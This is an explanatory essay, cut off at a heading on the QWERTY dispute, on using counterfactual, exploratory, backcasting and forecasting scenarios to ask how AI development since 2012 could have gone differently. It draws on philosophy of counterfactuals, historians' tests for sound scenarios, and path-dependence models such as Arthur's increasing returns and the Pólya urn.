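# Scenario methods for exploring how AI development could have gone differently

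## The path AI took and the question of alternatives

Scenario methods are structured ways of reasoning about courses of events other than the one that happened or the one people expect. Historians use them to judge how much a single decision or accident mattered. Armies, companies and governments use them to prepare for futures they cannot predict, or to work out how to reach a future they want. Goeminne and Mutombo trace their use in planning to the 1950s in *The Field of Scenarios*, beginning with the circle around Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military.

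These methods have been applied to artificial intelligence (AI) because people disagree about whether it had to develop as it did. Between 2012 and 2026, the field moved from separate programs that were each good at one task to a few very large models that can attempt almost any task involving text or code. Some people think AI could hardly have developed differently. Others think that particular choices about money, publication and products set its trajectory (the sequence of designs, products, investments and rules through which a technology develops). They think other choices would have led to smaller, more specialised or more public systems.

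### Language models, training compute and scaling

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The model's loss measures how bad its predictions are. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, so a model trained only to predict text can also translate, summarise and answer questions.

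Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

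Scaling means improving AI models mainly by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Researchers can also improve a model through a better design, cleaner data or extra training on human judgements. Companies do all of this at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much of the progress came from scale.

### From 2012 to 2026

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its parameters. This one had 60 million parameters, learned from 1.3 million images, and made considerably fewer errors than the best earlier systems. Neural networks were decades old by then, but the researchers used newer hardware, graphics chips (GPUs)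 that were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

Language took longer to benefit because the usual networks for text processed a sentence one position at a time, which left much of a GPU idle. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google removed that bottleneck with the transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The transformer is a network that compares every position in a text directly with every other, so a chip can process all of them in parallel during training. The team built it for translation and trained the larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs.

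Other groups then used the design for general language models and kept enlarging them. The biggest went from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion in roughly two years, as Brown and colleagues recount. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at the company OpenAI, put numbers on what the extra size bought. With enough data, they found, loss falls with the number of parameters along a smooth curve:

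L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16 per cent. Similar curves held for data and for compute, while the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) made little difference. A laboratory could now estimate how much better a larger model would predict before paying for it. Building one was still a bet, because the largest model behind the curves had 1.5 billion parameters, loss is only an indirect measure of usefulness, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten at some point.

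OpenAI made that bet with GPT-3, which it described in May 2020 and which was over a hundred times larger than any model in that study. Training it took around 14,000 times the compute of the 2017 translation model, so the eight-GPU machine that trained the earlier model would have needed about 130 years. Surprisingly, GPT-3 could often do a new task without retraining, given only a typed instruction and perhaps a few examples. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to do a new task normally collected thousands of examples and retrained the model on them. GPT-3 beat specially trained models on a trivia test taken without reference material, but it struggled to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Even with these uneven results, it weakened one practical reason for building a separate system for every task.

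With GPT-3, OpenAI also changed how it released its models. According to its later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI had released GPT-2, the previous model, in stages and finally published the weights (the model's parameters) so that anyone could run it. It did not publish GPT-3's weights. Instead, from 11 June 2020, selected customers could send text to the model over the internet and receive text back through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run models of that size, and the company could cut off anyone who misused them.

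OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). The company had people write sample conversations and rank alternative answers, trained a second model to predict their rankings, and used that model's scores to adjust the chatbot. It then put the chatbot on a free website as a "research preview". Scale had produced the raw ability, but the mass market came from a product decision that OpenAI could have made differently or later.

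By December 2026 the leading models work as agents that carry out long jobs on their own, writing and running code, using other software and checking the results. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes more than 1,000 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model that wrote a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. AI also does part of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March, though people remain central to the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March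 2028. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that additions of AI computing capacity double every nine months and that 72 per cent of the world's total since 2022 has gone to the United States. Training runs have grown less than this might suggest. A forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times GPT-3's figure, though a reply points out that the very largest may have used more.

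### Three questions about alternatives, and a fourth about likelihood

People who say that AI "didn't have to be like this" may mean that it would have turned out differently if, for example, OpenAI had published GPT-3, that it could still change course, or that they want something else and would like to know how to get it. These claims need separate evidence, and none of them is a prediction. The differences are easier to see in an invented case, a publicly funded programme that builds hospital AI to read scans and draft letters to patients.

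A counterfactual scenario is a reasoned account of what would have followed if a stated past event had been different. For example, a writer might ask what hospitals in several European countries would be using in 2026 if their governments had agreed to fund an AI programme for them in autumn 2020, a few months after OpenAI put GPT-3 behind its API. The agreement is the branch point, the moment at which the imagined history leaves the real one. Everything before it stays the same, including the transformer, the scaling laws and the price of chips in 2020. The writer can't check the conclusion, because that version of 2026 never happened, but can check many of the details behind it against records. These include how much computing power European public bodies owned, how long hospitals took to share patient data in comparable projects, and whether any minister was considering the idea.

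If a health ministry instead launched the programme in January 2027, the outcome might depend largely on two things outside its control: whether hospitals agree to share their records, and whether commercial general-purpose models keep getting cheaper. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, for a given level of performance, AI prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. Combining two possible answers to each question gives four stories, including one in which the programme gets excellent data but still loses its hospitals to a commercial product that costs almost nothing. Each story is an exploratory scenario, an account of what could happen from today under stated assumptions, without a claim that it is desirable or likely. Goeminne and Mutombo distinguish external scenarios, which vary what the planner cannot control, from strategic ones, which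 vary what the planner does. The ministry could write strategic scenarios about training its own small model or adapting somebody else's, then look for a plan that works in most of the four stories.

Backcasting means describing a desired future first, then working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. A patients' group, for example, might want every public hospital in 2040 to use AI that the hospital's own staff can inspect and that no single supplier can withdraw. For staff to inspect these systems in 2040, somebody has to train them in the 2030s, and a parliament has to fund the training before that. Planners mostly use the method when existing structures prevent small adjustments from reaching the target. Goeminne and Mutombo give its usual horizon as 25 to 50 years, which is a very long time in a field where agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks in seven months.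 Backcasting also states its value judgement at the start, and a reader who does not care who owns hospital software has no reason to follow the steps, however sound they are.

A forecaster, unlike any of these people, states what is likely to happen, ideally with a probability. To take an invented example, a forecaster might give a 15 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 a publicly funded model will read scans in more than half of the public hospitals of at least one European country. In 2031 anyone will be able to check whether this happened. One result proves little about a 15 per cent forecast, but over a few hundred such forecasts an observer can see whether the events came true about as often as the forecaster said.

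The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts studies of the future by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. It counts forecasts as a type of scenario, which Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have rejected. It has no category for counterfactual scenarios, because all its questions are about the future. What-if studies are sets of forecasts that split at one event. For example, one might estimate the hospital programme's chance of success if parliament funds it, and its chance if parliament does not. Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real studies to be hybrids, and cite the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios as an example.

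Mixing different kinds of claims is harmless as long as readers can tell which kind they are reading. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model to trace population, production and pollution through the coming decades. Many readers took its curves as predictions, and when these seemed to fail, interest in studying the future declined for a while. Goeminne and Mutombo think those readers misunderstood the exercise, which described where the world was heading if nothing fundamental changed. Readers can easily make the same mistake with vivid stories about AI.

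### Why people ask

Some people want to assign credit or blame, which always involves a counterfactual, even if unstated. Those who blame OpenAI because leading models are closed assume that the models would otherwise have stayed open. If a rival would have closed off the first commercially valuable model within a year or so anyway, OpenAI's decision changed less than its critics suppose.

Others want to know which decisions mattered. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, do not assume that the present situation was inevitable. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.) They work backwards from today's products, looking for small changes that had large effects and for dead ends that show what else was possible. One of their main turning points is the release of GPT-3 through an API, and they call the open research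 model that OpenAI gave up at that point "the most consequential pathway not taken". That is a strong claim about an alternative they describe in only a few sentences. OpenAI's point about cost also weakens it somewhat, since few outsiders could have afforded to run the model in 2020, even with the weights.

The most practical reason to ask how AI could have developed differently is to find choices that are still open. Fletcher and Khan name several, including public computing power, government purchasing rules, and smaller, specialised systems. The past is an uncertain guide to which options are still practical. Path dependence, the way early events shape where a process ends up, can make an option that was cheap in 2020 very expensive today. Options can also become cheaper. In 2020, a health ministry that wanted its own language model comparable to GPT-3 had to train one. Now it can download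 an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3 and spend its budget on hospital data and testing.

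## What makes a counterfactual scenario sound

A counterfactual is a conditional sentence of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. In historical work, A is normally something that did not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the Kennedy assassination to show how these sentences differ from ordinary conditionals. The ordinary conditional "if Lee Harvey Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is about what actually happened in 1963, and it is true because somebody certainly shot Kennedy. The counterfactual "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is about a hypothetical 1963 in which Oswald didn't kill him, and as far as anyone knows it is false.

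A counterfactual scenario joins many such sentences into a chain that starts at a branch point.

### Closest worlds and causal models

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that even a simple counterfactual depends on many unstated assumptions. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room. Anyone who accepts it holds some facts fixed, such as the oxygen in the room, and gives up others, such as the match staying unlit. Goodman looked for a rule for choosing which facts to keep, but could not state one without relying on other counterfactuals.

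Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) analyzed counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On their account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in all of the closest worlds where A happens. Worlds where someone strikes the match in normal air are closer to the real one than worlds where someone has first pumped the air out, so the match would have lit if someone had struck it. Lewis at first took "closest" to mean most similar overall. In 1975, Kit Fine found a problem with this, using an example in which President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles at Russia. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than a world where the war happens, so overall similarity gives the wrong answer.

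Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria that make a possible world close to ours. The most important is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, followed by matching real history exactly for as long as possible, and then avoiding even small violations. Approximate resemblance after the histories diverge counts for little or nothing. In practice, a scenario writer keeps the past unchanged until just before A, makes one small change to bring A about, and lets events take their normal course.

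The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed another account, which doesn't rely on similarity. A causal model consists of variables, equations showing how some variables depend on others, and the variables' actual values. To evaluate a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the background as it was, replaces the equation for the variable in A with the value A specifies, and recomputes everything that depends on that variable.

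Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, uses an example that works well for both accounts. On a fine day with high air pressure, would there have been a storm if the barometer had shown a low reading? In the closest worlds the weather is the same as it was, and something small moves the needle, such as a finger. There is no storm. The causal model needs three lines:

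pressure = high

reading = pressure

storm = yes if pressure is low, otherwise no

The analyst deletes the second line and sets the reading to low. In the model, the reading doesn't affect the pressure, so the pressure stays high and the third line still gives no storm. Someone who only sees a barometer fall should expect bad weather, but the counterfactual changes the reading alone, so it can separate a cause from a symptom.

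The accounts can disagree about chance events. Suppose a gambler declines to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. Most people would say that the gambler would have won by betting. In a causal model, the bet has no influence on the coin, so the coin still lands heads. On Lewis's ranking, a world in which the coin lands tails is about as close as one in which it lands heads, because the toss comes after the departure from real history. Lewis admitted not knowing what to make of such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Historians face the same problem whenever a storm or a close election comes after their branch point. The causal model is more useful to them because it lets them keep whatever the change does not affect, although nobody has a full list of what an event in a real society affects.

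A scenario's author has to decide what the question is about, because the answer depends on it. W. V. Quine imagined Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. It is natural to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, but catapults if it is about his choice of weapons.

### The charge of speculation

Most academic historians see little value in counterfactuals as a source of knowledge, according to *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (Maar, 2014). E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, called them "parlour games". In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy lays out the specific criticisms, which are that writers pick their turning points arbitrarily, guess at what follows, and tend to reach conclusions that suit their politics. Richard Evans,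 a more recent critic, finds wishful thinking throughout the genre. Another problem is that nobody can test a counterfactual directly.

The usual defence of counterfactuals is that historians who write about causes already make counterfactual claims. If the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War, then without it the war would probably not have happened, at least not when and how it did. Carr wrote that the study of history is a study of causes, and Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, finds an implicit counterfactual in Carr's own work. Carr's claim that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Virmajoki goes further and argues that a sequence of events explains nothing unless the historian shows how the outcome would have changed if something earlier had been different.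 Judgements of inevitability also require counterfactuals because, as Nolan argues in *The Possibilities of History*, historians can't sort inevitable developments from accidental ones by listing only what happened.

An event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a window a moment before Billy's rock would have hit it. Suzy broke the window, but it would have broken even if she hadn't thrown her rock. Cases like this are one reason philosophers have come to doubt any simple definition of causes in terms of counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the dispute.

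The reply also supports much less than many scenario writers need. Carr's view of Stalin committed him to the claim that Soviet socialism would have been different, but not to any claim about who would have governed in 1950. Virmajoki accepts Helen Zhao's 2023 point that historians can often follow single counterfactual statements but find long narratives much harder. So the reply works for a counterfactual of a sentence or two, but a writer who wants to fill a whole alternative decade has to justify each further step.

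Indirect evidence for or against a counterfactual can be quite strong. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former officials and many scholars maintained that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had acted more firmly beforehand. But Lebow reports that, according to evidence from the Gorbachev era, Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, expected an invasion of Cuba, and sent the missiles secretly because he feared the American navy would stop them. The counterfactual had shaped American policy for years, and it lost most of its support once people could read Soviet documents and interview Soviet officials. Some counterfactuals are even better supported than some claims about real events. Virmajoki is more confident that nobody would have measured the bending of starlight in 1919 without the astronomer Arthur Eddington than he is of any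 account of what happened to the lost English colony at Roanoke.

Nolan's *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals* gives eight reasons for historians to take an interest in counterfactuals, and four of them do not depend on knowing which counterfactuals are true. Someone who wants to say how AI would have developed after a different decision in 2020 does need to know which are true, and so needs rules for judging them.

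### Six tests for a scenario

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed the best-known set of tests for a sound counterfactual in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Later writers have mostly kept their six tests and argued about how strictly to apply them.

The author of a counterfactual scenario should, above all, state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow, and should change one cause at a time. Levy considers "If Franz Ferdinand had survived" too vague, because the assassin might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired, and Austria-Hungary would have reacted differently in each case. "No war" could mean no Austro-Serbian war or no world war, in that summer or for several years. But too much detail makes a scenario improbable, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If a story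 has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a chance of only about 33 per cent. Levy therefore recommends a moderate amount of detail.

A scenario's assumptions about what follows from the original change must be logically consistent with that change and with each other. The standard example of a failure comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued in 1964 that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. He based this partly on the claim that other transport would have filled the gap, including motor vehicles invented earlier than they really were. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars that early could also have built railways.

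Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, thinks this objection asks too much, and gives the example of bacteria that double every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 bacteria at the third count, there would have been 16,000 at the next. The doubling rule makes 8,000 impossible at that point, and yet everyone can follow the reasoning. An author may simply remove the railways, as the analyst moved the needle of the barometer, and keep every theory about how economies work. I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶i̶s̶ ̶

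form, Fogel's exercise is a way of measuring what railways contributed to growth. I think Virmajoki is right about that, but Elster's objection still holds against the early cars. Anyone who adds them is describing how an America without railways would have developed, and then has to explain why nobody there built a railway. Levy suggests that laws or financial rules might have blocked them.

Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule, means that a counterfactual should change as little of the known past as possible. Al Gore winning the 2000 American presidential election is a good antecedent because it requires changing only a few ballots in Florida. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad one because whatever made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effects. Levy also considers why people did not take an option. If a message went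 astray, the scenario writer may imagine that it arrived. If leaders rejected the option because they thought its disadvantages were too great, choosing it would have required different leaders or different disadvantages, which is no longer a small change.

Virmajoki denies that a counterfactual must always start from a plausible change. An author who wants to know whether X caused Y can stipulate that X was absent, however unlikely that was. I would still require a plausible change from anyone who wants to show that history could easily have gone another way, because an unlikely one can't show that. People who say that AI "didn't have to be like this" are usually making this kind of claim.

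Theoretical consistency means that the links in the story agree with well-established theories. Levy concedes that international relations has few of these, and Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less worried and proposes mapping the possible histories that each theory allows. Such a map helps with exploring possibilities but does little to help decide who was to blame.

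Where good statistics exist, the story should also agree with them. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter used life-insurance data from before the First World War to estimate how many British men of each age would have died during the war years if there had been no war. Winter then compared these estimates with the actual deaths to find the war's toll by age group. Few political questions have such data, and Levy would accept other evidence, such as documents recording what leaders intended to do.

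Projectability, the last test, guards against principles that an author has made up for one story. The principle should have consequences that can be checked in other real cases. For example, many counterfactuals assume that individual leaders matter. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken checked this by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck largely decides whether an attempt succeeds. Levy reports that the successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while the failed ones did not. Virmajoki warns that such checks are often slow and inconclusive, since a prediction may fail because some other assumption is wrong.

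### When history returns to its old course

A scenario can pass all six tests and still go wrong by stopping too early. In February 1965 Vietcong fighters attacked an American base at Pleiku, and some accounts treat the attack as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars because another would come along soon. If Bundy was right, removing the attack would only have delayed the escalation. Lebow calls an event that returns history to its earlier course a second-order counterfactual, and Levy prefers the term "redirecting counterfactual".

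Suppose, for illustration, that a country is ready for war and that each month brings a 10 per cent chance of an incident that would start one. The chance of at least one within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. An author who removes the first incident has therefore probably only delayed the war by some months. In real cases, people usually disagree about whether the underlying conditions would have lasted.

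Frank Harvey's study of a Gore presidency concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq in 2003, contrary to what many people assume. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, the views of his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence and Saddam Hussein's probable behaviour. Other scholars contest his conclusion. Levy argues that a small, plausible change at the start does not guarantee a different result.

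Counterfactuals are harder to judge the further they extend in time, because each additional year gives other events a chance to interfere. Levy therefore trusts short-range counterfactuals most. For instance, an inventor's absence may matter a great deal over the following year but very little over the following decade if others were working on the same problem.

### An atomic bomb in the 1930s

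In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) apply counterfactual reasoning to nuclear technology. In real history, the physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and offered it to the British War Office, which turned it down. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

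Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the breakthroughs had come in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression and the rise of Hitler. Germany or Japan might have sought the bomb for conquest. There might have been short, devastating nuclear wars, or fear of the weapons might have prevented the Second World War. Virmajoki and Laakkonen are fairly confident that the years from the late 1930s to the mid-1940s would have looked drastically different, but they do not choose between these outcomes.

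The example is unclear because sometimes the discovery of fission is moved to the early 1930s and sometimes the finished bomb is. The real interval between the discovery and the first test was six years and seven months. At the same pace, a discovery in early 1932 would have led to a first test in the second half of 1938. A finished bomb in 1932 would have required the discovery of fission in about 1925, but James Chadwick didn't identify the neutron, the particle that sets off fission, until 1932.

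The minimal-rewrite rule counts against a bomb in 1932, which would require a different history of physics. Discovering fission in 1932 would be a smaller change, but still a large one, because someone would have had to bombard uranium with the newly discovered neutron almost at once. The best branch point is probably 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome did bombard uranium with neutrons but misread the results. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed up on her idea. If someone had done so that autumn, the same interval between discovering fission and building a bomb would have led to a bomb in the spring of 1941, in the middle of the war instead of before it.

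Virmajoki and Laakkonen's scenario has a problem of logical consistency in its politics. It keeps much of the 1930s as it was, including appeasement and the flight of scientists from Nazi Germany. But if fission had been known before Hitler took power, the German government would have had a strong reason to keep the physicists it in fact drove out. A scenario with both the expulsions and an early German bomb needs an explanation of who built the bomb. Appeasement, too, was a response to the weapons countries had at the time.

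Theory does not settle the outcome either. Some argue that nuclear weapons deter war, others that desperate or fanatical governments would use them, and the scenario is consistent with both arguments. Statistics do not help, because only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, against an enemy that had none. As for projectability, the principle that timing and context shape a technology's effects is so general that it would fit almost any result. A narrower principle, such as that governments under military threat build weapons faster, could be checked against later nuclear programmes.

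There is also an obvious way history could have returned to its old course. Governments in the Depression might have declined to pay for a bomb, as the War Office declined Szilard's patent, and left the work until war came. The discovery would then have changed little before 1939. The confident conclusion is therefore safe only if finished bombs exist in the early 1930s, which is very hard to arrange. It is doubtful if the only change is an earlier discovery, which is more plausible.

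Virmajoki and Laakkonen do not claim to know what would have happened, and say the exercise is meant to stir the imagination. It works as an illustration, but real history illustrates their point about timing almost as well, since Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission only nine months before war broke out in Europe.

### Pairing AI scenarios with scenarios of society

The method Virmajoki and Laakkonen draw from the example is called the dual approach. Planners write one set of scenarios about a context in which people might use AI, from the whole world to a small group, and another about how AI technology might develop. Then they "inject" the AI scenarios into the contexts and work out what would happen in each combination. Ordinary scenario planning also crosses one uncertainty with another, but the dual approach requires planners to develop both sets properly before combining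 them, so that society is more than a backdrop to the technology.

The worked example concerns universities and clustering software, which finds groups of related items in data without human labels. The software could, for instance, reveal that researchers in distant departments are studying the same problem under different names.

| | The university keeps disciplines apart | The university encourages work across disciplines |
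|---|---|---|
| Advanced clustering software | Few people use it, and its suggestions clash with the departmental structure | Collaboration speeds up and new fields emerge, with a risk of relying too much on the software |
| No advanced clustering software | Existing boundaries harden | Collaboration grows more slowly, through traditional ways of finding partners |

They fill in the right-hand column with the real case of a university that moved internal funds to research platforms in which several departments had to take part. The departments clashed over money, the division of labour and publications. Software might suggest a better way to divide the funds, but it wouldn't change the total or the politics. A planner who looked only at what the software can do would probably miss this.

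One drawback of the approach is the number of scenarios it produces. Four AI scenarios and four contexts make 16 combinations, and the three time bands that Virmajoki and Laakkonen suggest (up to five years, five to 15, and beyond) raise the number to 48. They ask planners to discard implausible or inconsistent combinations, but offer no way to estimate how likely the remaining ones are. The table also treats the software and the university as separate, although Virmajoki and Laakkonen expect each to change the other. After a few years, a university that has bought the software, trained its staff on it and reorganised its funding around it no longer matches the original scenario, and would find it much harder to choose a different system.

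## How momentum builds behind one line of technology

Technological momentum is the tendency of a large technical system to keep its direction because money, skills and institutions have grown around it. A university that has reorganised itself around one piece of software is a small example. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea while studying electric power and the chemical industry. He counted banks, regulators, utility companies and engineering schools as parts of a power system, along with turbines and cables. Society shapes such a system while it is young, but as it matures and more people depend on it as it is, the system increasingly shapes society.

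*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares the electricity supply of London and Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one cheap, unified system. London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, so people might use several incompatible kinds of electricity in one day. British engineers were as capable as American ones, and the cause was political. Since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that kept utilities within the boundaries of local authorities, which wanted to be able to regulate or buy them.

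An earlier study by Hughes, from 1969, covers a more mature technology. The German company BASF learned to make ammonia, for fertiliser and explosives, by combining gases at very high pressure. After the First World War it still had the plants and the engineers, so it looked for other uses for them, first making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imported oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had joined, got a price guarantee from Hitler's government.

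Momentum differs from technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and human choices do little to change it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that, for Hughes, a technology's course depends on social pressures as well as on what the science and the materials allow. People can still change a mature system, but it is harder than changing a new one. Britain finally set up a national grid with a standard frequency under an act of 1926, which came 44 years after Parliament's first law on electric lighting.

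### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Hughes's account does not cover how big an early lead must be to decide the outcome. The economist W. Brian Arthur answered this question for a simplified market, first in a 1983 working paper and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He assumed increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next buyer as more people adopt it. This can happen because engineers learn from experience or because users benefit from using the same system as others.

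Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. In Puffert's *Path Dependence*, which adapts its numbers from Arthur, a buyer initially gets 10 units of value from the preferred technology and 8 from the other. Each purchase adds 0.1 units to the value of the purchased technology for all later buyers.

At first all buyers choose the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B drifts up and down like a tally of coin tosses. But once either technology is more than 20 purchases ahead, its extra value outweighs the other group's preference, and every later buyer chooses it. Reaching that lead takes 441 purchases on average. Either technology can win, and nobody could predict which from the buyers' tastes or the products' qualities.

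Neither outcome is better overall in that version. Arthur also considered a technology that starts out worse but improves faster:

value of A = 10 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of A)

value of B = 4 + 0.3 × (earlier buyers of B)

The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 purchases the buyers have received 1,495 units of value in total, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

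Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people can often foresee such a loss and prevent it. A company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. With these numbers, it would have to give the first 20 buyers discounts worth 63 units in total, after which B would be at least as attractive as A without a discount. If the company waited until 100 people had bought A, it would have to subsidise 54 buyers at a total cost of about 435 units, about seven times as much, even though B is as good as before.

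### An urn with one red and one blue ball

The Pólya urn is an even simpler model of how early events can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another ball of the same colour.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn now has two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is two thirds. After another red it is three quarters. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one quarter, compared with one eighth for three heads in a row with a fair coin.

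*The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that when the urn holds 100 balls, it is equally likely to contain any number of red balls from 1 to 99. If the process continues forever, the share of red settles at a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

The early draws largely determine the final share of red balls. The first draw moves the share from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If 7 of the first 10 balls in the urn are red, the final share has a 95 per cent chance of being between 40 and 93 per cent. If 700 of the first 1,000 are red, the range is only 67 to 73 per cent.

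A small change to the rule makes the urn's early history almost irrelevant. Suppose each draw adds two balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. Another theorem that Mailler describes shows that the urn then ends up half red and half blue, even if it started with a million red balls and one blue. A historian who asks what would have happened without a particular early event needs to know which rule the real process resembles. If it resembles this second rule, as McGeorge Bundy's streetcar remark implied about Vietnam, removing the event changes little in the long run.

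### Path dependence, lock-in and inefficiency

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events, some of them accidental. Lock-in is the stage at which switching to an alternative has become very difficult or expensive. An outcome is inefficient if people could have done better overall. A process can be path dependent and reach lock-in without its outcome being inefficient, although writers often treat the three as the same thing.

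Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road might lead more drivers to choose the left. Soon everyone drives on the left and no driver can safely change alone, but nobody is worse off, because the right would have been no better. Lock-in need not be permanent, as Sweden showed when it moved all its traffic from the left to the right on one day in September 1967.

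Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a bad outcome is a market failure only if people knew of a better option and could have reached it at an acceptable cost. If nobody could have known at the time, the choice was unlucky but not irrational. David, whose work on the typewriter keyboard started much of the dispute, replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that their classification is of limited use to historians and misleading about policy.

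Britain's small railway coal wagons may meet even the strict test. According to Puffert, Peter Scott found that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, regulations protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until a large proportion of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Scott did not calculate whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the rules earlier.

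### The dispute over QWERTY

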